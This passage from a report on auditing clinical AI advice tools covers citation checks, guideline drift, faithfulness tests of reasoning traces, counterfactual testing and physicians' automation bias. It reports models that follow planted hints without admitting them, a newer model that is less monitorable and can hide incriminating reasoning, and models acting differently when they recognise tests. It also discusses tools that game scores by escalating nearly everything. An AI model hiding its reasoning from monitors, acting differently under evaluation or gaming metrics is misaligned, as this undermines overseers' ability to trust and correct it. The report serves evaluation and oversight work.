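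Just over half of the invented references had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others, so a missing identifier is a useful warning. But three invented references had working identifiers. A program that checks only whether a link opens would have passed them, so the check should also compare the title and authors in the reference with those at the link.

Retrieval largely prevents wrong citations, because the tool can cite a document it has been given. Without retrieval, models are unreliable at citing even well-known guidelines. In CPGBench, the best model named the right guideline less than a third of the time. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used American orthopaedic guidelines, found that 49.34% of citations were correct in every detail. The paper calls this figure an upper bound on reliability because the evaluation did not cover whether the cited studies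 supported the advice.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested whether cited sources support the statements models make. They put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses contained something that the cited sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its responses had at least one such statement.

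These two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements are concentrated in certain responses. If responses are of similar length, those with any unsupported statements have, on average, about 60% of their statements unsupported by the sources. A reviewer who finds one unsupported statement should therefore check all the others in that response.

The checking was itself automated. In an earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the automated checker agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. That is good enough for comparing models, but a hospital would still want a person to read the passages behind any advice that could cause serious harm. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for checking a long answer one claim at a time, since a source may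 support only part of a sentence.

The results for GPT-4o also weaken Alu and Oluwadare's expectation that, in their unbuilt logging framework, restricting a model to retrieved sources will ensure that a known source supports every assertion. A model with the right passages can still misstate them, which may be why their design includes a second model to check the citations.

A guideline can be genuine and accurately cited but out of date. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a guideline had changed. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. So a vendor's assurance that training data runs to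 a certain month is weak evidence that the model knows the guidelines of the month before. Adding search tools changed accuracy by −3.15% to +14.14%.

Supplying the new text helps, but models don't always apply all of it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. A language model then judged the answers:

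| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Full application is a strict standard, and many of the failures were minor omissions. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found that 144 had not fully applied the change. Of those, 61 were clinically incorrect. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but it did not significantly increase full application. So a log entry showing that the tool retrieved version 3.2 doesn't prove that it applied the 365-day limit.

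Outdated advice can be hard to spot because the evidence behind it was once valid. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from an American thyroid cancer guideline. Someone following the 2024 version might have waited for a scan before choosing a treatment. The first 2025 version added that immediate treatment may be most appropriate for some invasive or fast-growing disease. An explanation that accurately cited the 2024 version would look sound to anyone who did not know about the change.

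The right protocol depends on place as well as date. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that diagnostic thresholds and approved drugs vary by country, and that models trained mostly on American text may default to American practice. A program can compare the cited version of a protocol with the hospital's list of protocols in force, but a clinician has to judge whether the cited rule suits a patient with several illnesses.

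### Why a reasoning trace proves little

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. It can be plausible, and even medically correct, without being faithful. A model produces its reasoning text in the same way as the rest of its output. The answer may depend on that text, but it may also depend on something in the prompt that is missing from the text.

Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. One is to plant a cue, such as a hint at the answer, and see whether the model follows it and, if so, mentions it in its explanation. The other is to remove or alter part of the reasoning, or the facts it relies on, and see whether the answer changes. Both methods go back to general work from 2023. That year, Turpin and colleagues showed that the position of the answer options could sway a model without its explanation mentioning this. In early work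 on Claude models, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers cut the model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to medicine. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In the planted-cue test, they added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when option B was wrong.

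| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong answer hinted at | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

A simple text search counted the mentions, so it may have missed subtle ones. The hint was also blunt, and these models learn to follow instructions. The result still matters for an audit. If a request for lisinopril includes the sentence "my doctor always renews this", a tool could approve the renewal because of that sentence but write an explanation about potassium.

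For the removal test, each model had to support its reasoning with short quotations from the question. Afolabi and colleagues then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that the stated steps often did not determine it. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could lose one and still answer correctly. The researchers acknowledge that removing one step at a time can't capture reliance on a combination of clues.

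They also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, but this is misleading and much weaker evidence than the hint test. The comparison is between the rate of help among questions the model first got wrong and the rate of harm among questions it first got right. ChatGPT-5 got only eight wrong, and the average accuracy of all three models fell slightly after removals.

Afolabi and colleagues summarise two medical studies from 2025 that raise similar concerns. MedOmni-45° used seven kinds of hint and found no model that was at once highly accurate, open about the hints and resistant to misleading ones. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers", and every model's accuracy fell substantially. This suggests that the models rely partly on matching familiar patterns, though the study didn't test their explanations.

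Nobody seems to have properly tested how to tell a real check from a claimed one in the kind of advice a hospital would audit. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, found only one clinical study that removed parts of the reasoning to test their effect, and it used multiple-choice questions. One person screened the literature, so the review may have missed other studies.

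Newer models don't necessarily give more revealing traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect its behaviour from its reasoning. Astra can better control what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

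These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and none of the tests concerned medical advice. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but it concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning. If a hospital's vendor moves to a newer model, the reasoning traces may be less informative than before.

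### What a trace can support

Some researchers think criticism of reasoning traces goes too far. One paper listed in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention a hint. An incomplete explanation may still be accurate in what it includes, but the omission is a problem for an audit if the missing part decided the case.

The better defence of traces is that they can help physicians catch a model's mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with radiology cases in which physicians gained more from a model that explained its answer step by step than from one that listed possible diagnoses. This seems to have been mainly because the steps helped them judge whether the answer was correct. A physician can spot a misread scan or a wrong drug dose in an explanation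 even if the explanation is not how the model reached its answer.

Reviewers can therefore use a trace to decide which records to check. If the lisinopril tool writes "no recent potassium, but the patient has been stable for years", the reviewer should search for every renewal without a laboratory query. If it writes "potassium 4.4, within limits", the reviewer should look for 4.4 in the laboratory system's log. Finding it shows that the tool received the result, but not that the tool based its advice on it.

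A structured record gives the reviewer more evidence than prose does. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an agent that records each decision in a fixed format, with the likely diagnoses and its confidence in them. A reviewer can see how these estimates change as results arrive. For 10 of 12 diseases, they changed most after the test that the guideline uses to confirm the diagnosis. Whenever the agent kept a wrong diagnosis, a reviewer could use the record to trace its rising confidence to a single imaging report, whose wording the agent had taken as the diagnosis. To confirm that a result caused a change, a reviewer can run the case again without that result, as the next section explains.

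### Having fixed code do the checks

A hospital can avoid much of this detective work by not leaving the required steps to the model. In the lisinopril tool, ordinary code could contain a rule like this:

```
fetch potassium and kidney function for this patient
if the query fails, or a result is missing,
   outside limits, or 365 or more days old:
       escalate to a clinician
otherwise:
       go to the next check
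```

The code decides whether to renew, and the model only writes the message to the patient. The main designs differ in how much they leave to the model:

| Design | Who runs the laboratory query? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses every step | The model, if it decides to | It skips the query or invents a result |
| The model chooses, and a program checks its report afterwards | The model, if it decides to | Nobody acts on the program's warning |
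| Code fetches the results, and the model decides | Code, every time | The model ignores a result |
| Code fetches the results and decides, and the model writes the message | Code, every time | The code gets wrong facts, or the message misstates the decision |

*DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that screens patients for diabetes risk, checks each report after a model has written it. Fixed code compares the report with the calculated risk, the values in the patient's record, the trends over time and the retrieved guideline passages. It can catch an altered number or a citation that no longer matches its source. It flags problems but does not block the report. That may be enough when a clinician reads the report before acting, but it would not stop a tool that issues prescriptions itself from acting on an error.

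Monitors that stop suspicious runs can also work poorly. Gurram tested one that withheld answers according to simple rules. It reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding more answers overall, and it did no better than withholding the same number at random. Requiring a successful laboratory query before every renewal is a narrower and more reliable rule because it doesn't depend on guessing which runs are suspicious.

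The requirement works only if the model has no other way to send a prescription. A reviewer should check that the model has no login of its own to the prescribing system, then make the laboratory query fail in a test and confirm that the tool escalates. If the code also makes the decision, the reviewer can read the rule that links the potassium result to the renewal. This restores an advantage of older rule-based systems. Alu and Oluwadare note that an auditor could reconstruct the path those systems took from input to recommendation.

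Fixed code is rigid, so it handles open-ended work badly. In their pathology review, Lu and colleagues describe agents that do such work by choosing each step based on what they have just found, much as a pathologist decides where to look on a slide. However, they found no prospective evidence that this flexibility improves care, and they consider fixed systems preferable for some tasks. Renewing lisinopril takes four known checks, so flexibility adds little there except in the conversation with the patient.

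A tool with fixed checks can still fail in that conversation. Suppose the tool asks a woman whether she might be pregnant, and she types "I don't think so, but my period is two weeks late." If the model passes this to the code as "no", the code will correctly apply the rule to a wrong fact and renew a drug that could harm a fetus. The log will contain an entry for every check, in the right order. A reviewer can find the error only if the hospital has kept the patient's own words.

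## Does the advice change when the facts or the protocol change?

A log can show that a tool fetched a potassium result, but a reviewer has to change the result to find out whether it affected the advice. In a counterfactual test, the reviewer reruns the case with one fact changed. The advice must change if the protocol treats that fact as decisive and stay the same if the protocol treats it as irrelevant.

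Suppose the lisinopril protocol sets an upper potassium limit of 5.5 mmol/L. In the original case, the patient's potassium is 4.5, she is not pregnant, and the tool correctly renews the prescription. The table shows four changes to that case, with results for an invented tool that queries the laboratory system every time but does not use the values it receives.

| Change | Required advice | Tool's advice | Result |
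|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium raised from 4.5 to 6.1 mmol/L | Escalate | Renew | Missed change |
| Pregnancy added | Escalate (hard stop) | Escalate | Correct |
| Laboratory result removed | Escalate | Renew | Missed change |
| Patient's name changed | Renew | Renew | Correct |

The test yields two error rates:

- *Missed-change rate*: the share of decisive changes after which the advice wrongly stayed the same (here two out of three).
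- *Needless-change rate*: the share of irrelevant changes after which the advice changed (here none out of one).

A real test needs many more pairs of cases. A tool that misses none of 100 decisive changes could still have a true miss rate of up to 3%.

Reviewers also have to score the original case, because a tool that escalated every request would give the required advice in the first three rows, and only the other cases would reveal the problem. The strictest score therefore counts a pair as correct only if the tool gets both versions right.

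Reviewers also have to allow for random variation. If a tool's advice differed in 5% of identical runs, about as often as the language model's did in the San Diego sepsis work, about 5% of name changes would seem to affect the advice even if names had no effect. Reviewers can run each version several times and check whether the advice differs more between versions than between identical runs. They should do this in a test copy of the system that can't send anything to a pharmacy.

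### Facts that should change the advice

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 28 language models changed their answers when the facts of a case changed. They took drug-safety rules from official sources, such as the American Geriatrics Society's criteria for drugs that may be unsuitable for older adults. From these rules they wrote 284 questions about fixed cases and 183 in which they changed a fact that determines whether the rule applies. Experts checked every question. The models answered each question separately, with no indication that some were related.

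| Model | Fixed cases | Changed facts | Warning applies | Warning no longer applies | Both cases of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Average of all 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

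Every model did worse on the changed facts, and even the best one got both cases right in fewer than half of the 89 pairs. Newer models may do better, but a hospital that looked only at accuracy on fixed cases would have judged all of these models much too favorably.

Most models did worse when they had to drop a warning than when they had to give one. In one example, the rule requires a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol when an older patient's kidney function is below 30 mL/min. The patient's was 52. Lingshu-32B noted this figure and concluded that no drug on the list needed a lower dose, but still selected tramadol as needing one because of a general concern about kidney disease. When models answered such questions incorrectly, they had mentioned the changed fact 85.6% of the time. A reviewer who found the kidney result in a reasoning trace would therefore have learned little about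 whether it determined the answer.

In a renewal tool, an unnecessary warning leads to an unnecessary escalation, which is usually less dangerous than a missed escalation. But the models also missed many warnings that did apply. Average accuracy depended heavily on the type of fact. It was 84.5% for pregnancy, 51.5% for kidney and dose thresholds, and 30.0% for rules that depend on another illness. A tool could easily fail the potassium row of the lisinopril table even if it passes the pregnancy row.

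The answer format may explain some of the difficulty with dropping warnings, because in some pairs the correct answer changes to "None of the above". Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a similar option can lower scores. In their exam test, mentioned in the previous section, a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct for 68 of the 100 altered questions, and the researchers tested six models on those 68.

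DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 81% to 43%. The other four models lost between 16 and 37 percentage points. (The losses listed for three models differ between the paper's text and its table.) Pattern matching may not explain the whole loss, because the altered question is also harder. The model has to reject every other option, including any that is nearly right. No physicians took the altered test, so it isn't clear how much their scores would have fallen.

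Removing a decisive fact is a separate test, because the tool should then usually stop instead of answering. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested this with 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed required a medical image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the images and 37.7% without them, while random guessing would give 20%. Gu and colleagues suspect that models used patterns in the answer options or remembered published questions.

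GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. An exam counts a refusal as a failure, but when there is no blood result, the lisinopril protocol would require the tool to escalate, which is equivalent to refusing. The other models may have guessed partly because the prompts told them to give only their chosen option and didn't offer a way to decline. A hospital's test should let the tool escalate, and should count a guess as an error even when it is right.

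Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, but drops this large suggest the models often failed to revise their answers.

### Facts that should not change it

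In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's consumer health tool changed its advice needlessly. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and ran each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had offered a misleading opinion, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

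The misleading opinions had the largest effect. When two adjacent urgency levels were reasonable, the tool's choice shifted in 3.3% of responses without such an opinion and 13.3% with one. Most of the shifted recommendations were still clinically acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. The difference between Black and white patients in how often the tool underestimated urgency could have been anywhere from −8 to +14 percentage points.

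The most worrying needless change in the advice involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results but in none of the versions with normal results added, although a normal blood count doesn't make a suicidal patient safer.

In the study's best-known result, the tool underestimated urgency in 52% of emergency responses (33 of 64). These 64 responses came from only four descriptions, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such error in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

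In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 descriptions to six other models and varied the format. In the original exam-like format, the models underestimated the urgency of the four emergencies in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages and let the models answer in prose, the rate was 50%. When the models answered the same messages with a single letter, the rate was 21%.

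Every prose answer that received a low rating advised seeing a doctor soon, often with an instruction to go to the emergency department if a test was abnormal. The scoring scale had no option for conditional advice. The effect was reversed in a separate asthma case that the researchers prepared. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it answered in prose.

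Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that tests that use the same clinical facts can produce quite different error rates. A hospital should therefore run counterfactual tests through the same screens, prompts and answer format that its tool uses with patients. The results don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers did not test it.

### Changing the protocol itself

Changing the patient's facts can't always distinguish a tool that follows the protocol from one that recalls common medical practice, because both will usually escalate a patient with a potassium of 6.1. To separate them, the reviewer can change the protocol. Suppose the test copy receives an amended version with a potassium limit of 4.2 instead of 5.5:

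| Patient's potassium | Original limit, 5.5 | Amended limit, 4.2 | Tool that recalls common practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Renew | Renew | Renew |
| 4.5 | Renew | Escalate | Renew |
| 6.1 | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |

Only the middle row is informative. A potassium of 4.5 is normal, so the amended protocol is the only reason for a tool to escalate. Reviewers can also use the amended limit to detect a tool that ignores the number and responds to the "high" flag that laboratories put beside abnormal results, because 4.5 would have no flag.

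*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* comes close to this test. It evaluated seven models on topics where guidelines had recently changed. With no guideline supplied, the models followed the current recommendation 70.9% of the time on average. Supplying the revised edition raised this by 15.0 percentage points, and supplying the superseded edition lowered it for every model, so the supplied text did influence the advice. But the models may have learned either edition in training, so an invented limit is a cleaner test.

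In Zeng and colleagues' study of revised guidelines, 116 revisions changed a threshold. The study's main model, the small Qwen3-4B, was less likely to apply a revision fully if the new recommendation was long. It recognised 94.5% of the revisions that replaced one recommendation with another, but fully applied only 41.1% of them. These results suggest that an amendment test should include long recommendations and replacements. However, the researchers scored the recommendation the model wrote, not its decisions about patients. A hospital should test both, because a tool could state the new limit correctly and then renew a prescription that exceeds it.

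More elaborate instructions may not make a model follow a protocol. Lu and colleagues asked small models to choose which scenario in a cancer guideline fitted a patient. Putting the guideline's entry rules in the prompt raised exact agreement from 38.3% to 59.5%. Worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts brought no consistent further gain, while ordinary code that applied the rules reached 79.9%. If a hospital keeps its potassium limit in code, it can amend the limit by changing one number. Testing whether the advice changes is still useful, because the old limit may remain elsewhere, such as in the model's message to the patient.

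A tool that passes the amendment test follows the text it is given, which is not always safe. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about the results of clinical trials, after replacing the real treatment in both the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The models mostly accepted the results. In one case, a model's reasoning suggested that a "SIM card" might be some flat, absorbable material. Even when the prompt told the models to be sceptical, the substitutions raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for any model.

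This response is partly fair, because the question asked what the studies showed. But suppose someone updating the lisinopril protocol enters the potassium limit as 55 instead of 5.5. A tool that followed the protocol exactly would renew the prescription for every patient with a recorded potassium result, since no living patient could exceed that limit. Reviewers should therefore test an absurd amendment as well as a plausible one, and expect the system to reject or escalate it. The simplest safeguard is a program that refuses to load any limit outside a range clinicians have approved.

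### Cases the tool has not seen

A vendor that knows the test cases can correct the tool's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Even if the vendor doesn't intend to do this, published cases may have been in the model's training data. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with a benchmark that researchers can regenerate with new questions.

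A hospital can do the same for its protocol. *MedGuideX (2026)* describes a suitable method, although its purpose is to train models. The researchers turned guidelines into executable functions, filled in patients' facts at random, and ran the functions to get the correct answers. They then changed some facts and ran the functions again. They made sure the cases covered every decision condition and that cases needing no diagnosis did not dominate. A hospital could use this method to create new lisinopril cases for each audit, with potassium results on both sides of the limit.

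Unseen cases may still look like tests. The case descriptions used to test ChatGPT Health contained exact durations, numbered inhaler doses and, in half the cases, vital signs or laboratory values with reference ranges. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that patients don't write with that precision. This matters because language models can change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite two general studies on this, including *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). Neither study examines clinical advisory tools, so they don't show whether a hospital's renewal tool would check potassium more carefully during a test.

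Reviewers can compare logs from announced tests and live use to check whether the tool behaves the same way in both. If it queries the laboratory system in every announced test but in only 97% of similar live requests, something differs between the two settings. The cause may be an ordinary fault, such as a laboratory connection that fails under heavy traffic, but the announced tests still overstated how often the tool follows the protocol.

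Reviewers can also test without warning. Health researchers sometimes send trained actors to clinics posing as patients, so that clinicians don't know which visit is the test. An actor could ask the lisinopril tool for a renewal and give an ambiguous answer about pregnancy, like the one in the previous section. This would test the conversation as well as the fixed checks. If a tool works only from the record, the hospital could instead place invented patients' records among the real ones.

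The hospital should tell staff that unannounced test cases will occur, without saying when, and make sure that no pharmacy dispenses a drug for one. It should also limit the number of tests, since each one that is escalated takes a clinician's time away from real patients. A tool like Doctronic's is harder to test this way because it verifies the patient's identity and retrieves a prescription history. A regulator could solve this by requiring the company to accept test identities, provided the company can't identify them to the tool.

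### Scoring well without following the protocol

Once a vendor knows how reviewers score its tool, it can improve the score without improving adherence. If a criterion asks whether the note mentions kidney function, the vendor can train the model to mention it every time. Vendors can also train on published pathways, such as those in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. This may teach a model to apply guidelines better, so it isn't cheating in itself. The hospital can check whether the model has learned this by testing it with an amended protocol limit, chosen after the vendor has fixed the version so that the model can't have been trained on it.

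A developer's own benchmark also can't replace testing on cases written by others. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside a benchmark that includes emergency triage, yet the outside vignettes still exposed problems with triage. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained the tool to do well on the benchmark.

The easiest way to game a safety measure is to escalate almost everything. Suppose 100 of 1,000 renewal requests require escalation. A tool that escalates all 1,000 misses no hard stop, but it makes 900 patients wait unnecessarily for a clinician. If an agreement rate counts only recommended renewals, a vendor can also inflate it by having the tool recommend only the easiest ones. Reviewers should publish the rate of unnecessary escalation next to the rate of wrong renewals so that readers can compare them, as they can with Utah's figures on Doctronic's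 overly cautious escalations.

Reviewers need the rates of both underestimated and overestimated urgency to tell a better tool from a merely more cautious one. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated urgency in 8% of high-risk responses, compared with 22% for Grok 4.1. It also overestimated urgency slightly less often across all responses (5.3% compared with 7.3%), so its advantage in high-risk cases did not come from sending more patients to urgent care.

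### What these tests can miss

A changed case has to remain believable. If a reviewer raises the potassium to 6.1 but leaves "blood tests normal" in the record, the tool may escalate because the record contradicts itself. Changing a patient's name from Maria to Mark may affect whether the pregnancy question applies. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)* asked language models to make the smallest realistic change that would make a different answer correct. One valid change raised the patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg in a question about a loading dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots. The researchers rejected changes that were too dramatic or circular, or that did not point to the new answer. A clinician should check cases the same way before a hospital relies on them.

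Testing every combination of facts is impractical, since ten facts with three possible values each produce 59,049 cases. Changing one fact at a time from a single starting case takes only 20 further runs, but it can miss a fault that depends on two facts together. For example, a tool might apply the potassium limit correctly except when the patient also asks about a new dose. A program can choose a few dozen cases that cover every pair of values for any two facts, but these can still miss faults that depend on three or more facts.

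A tool can also respond consistently to the facts while applying the wrong limit. One that used a potassium limit of 6.0 instead of 5.5 would pass the test in which potassium rises from 4.5 to 6.1. Reviewers need to test values close to the protocol's limit, such as 5.5 and 5.6, to check whether the tool applies it correctly. They also need to compare a blood test 364 days old with one 365 days old to check the limit on a test's age.

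Clinicians may also dispute the answer that the protocol requires. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to re-examine 15 contested triage responses, and the physician's own choice fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six. If a hospital's clinicians reject the required answer, the hospital should review the protocol before counting the case against the tool.

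## Are the human reviewers really checking?

A clinician who disputes the protocol's answer has at least read the case, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether a clinician who approves everything has read the cases.

Suppose reviewers accept 40% of a tool's recommendations without reading the case, and would agree with 85% of the rest. The observed agreement rate is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.91

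These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for Utah's pilots or any other. Quite different habits can produce the same 91%:

| Cases accepted unread | Agreement on cases read | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 91% |
| 40% | 85% | 91% |
| 70% | 70% | 91% |

Reviewers also miss failures in cases they don't read. If 20 of 1,000 renewals are dangerous and a reviewer notices 90% of the dangerous ones she reads, she stops 18 by reading everything. If she skips 40% of cases at random, she stops about 11.

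A reviewer can also read every case and still show automation bias. This leads to what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. A physician makes an error of commission if she signs a lisinopril renewal because the tool recommended it, with a potassium of 6.1 in front of her. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't think about pregnancy because the tool raised no warning.

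Asking reviewers whether they check is unlikely to show whether they do. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, one participant said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. Most said the physician remains responsible for the decision, but three recalled a case where they were at risk of being strongly influenced.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

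Researchers can measure how much clinicians defer to AI by deliberately giving them wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial of this kind in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

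Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). They also named the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. The flawed advice lowered performance even though reading it was optional. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

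The loss on the three flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, because the score also covers three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on the sound cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

Deference may not explain the whole gap. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from the help that physicians given sound advice received and the others did not. But two other studies suggest that wrong advice itself reduces accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

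Every participant in the Pakistani trial took the same 20-hour course, so the trial also can't show whether training helps. But that much training was not enough to make a physician's signature a reliable check.

Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 skin-disease questions each. The physicians answered each question, then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

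In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians who saw no passage supporting the model kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%), while those who thought a passage supported it did so in only 8 of 23 (35%). The errors were the model's own, and the researchers did not control which ones came with convincing passages, so those may have been the harder questions. The numbers are also small. Still, the result raises doubts about the FDA's approach to exempt tools, which relies on clinicians reviewing the basis of each recommendation.

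How a tool presents its advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis gave the same one in 25% to 31% of cases, and those who also saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30%. When the model listed five possible diagnoses with a wrong one at the top, the rate was 63% to 80%. These rates come from only four to seven wrong answers per format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided.

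### Does experience protect reviewers?

Experience seems to help, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
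|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern for ear infections. Medical students followed wrong advice most, and the least experienced physicians came next.

More recent evidence is more favorable to physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of a study by Xu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

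*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in routine care in which some physicians received a chatbot's report before seeing the patient. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the report, and it did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. This claim is too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually recommended what physicians would have done anyway. To measure deference, a study needs cases where the chatbot's recommendation differs from what the physician would have done without it.

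None of these experiments reproduces a queue of prescription renewals. Their error rates were often far higher than a hospital would tolerate, and reviewers who rarely see an error may be less alert to one. The Pakistani trial's registration, reproduced on MedPath, lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives for speed among the conditions that can worsen automation bias, and a physician approving renewals at the end of a shift may face all three.

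### An audit of the people who use the tool

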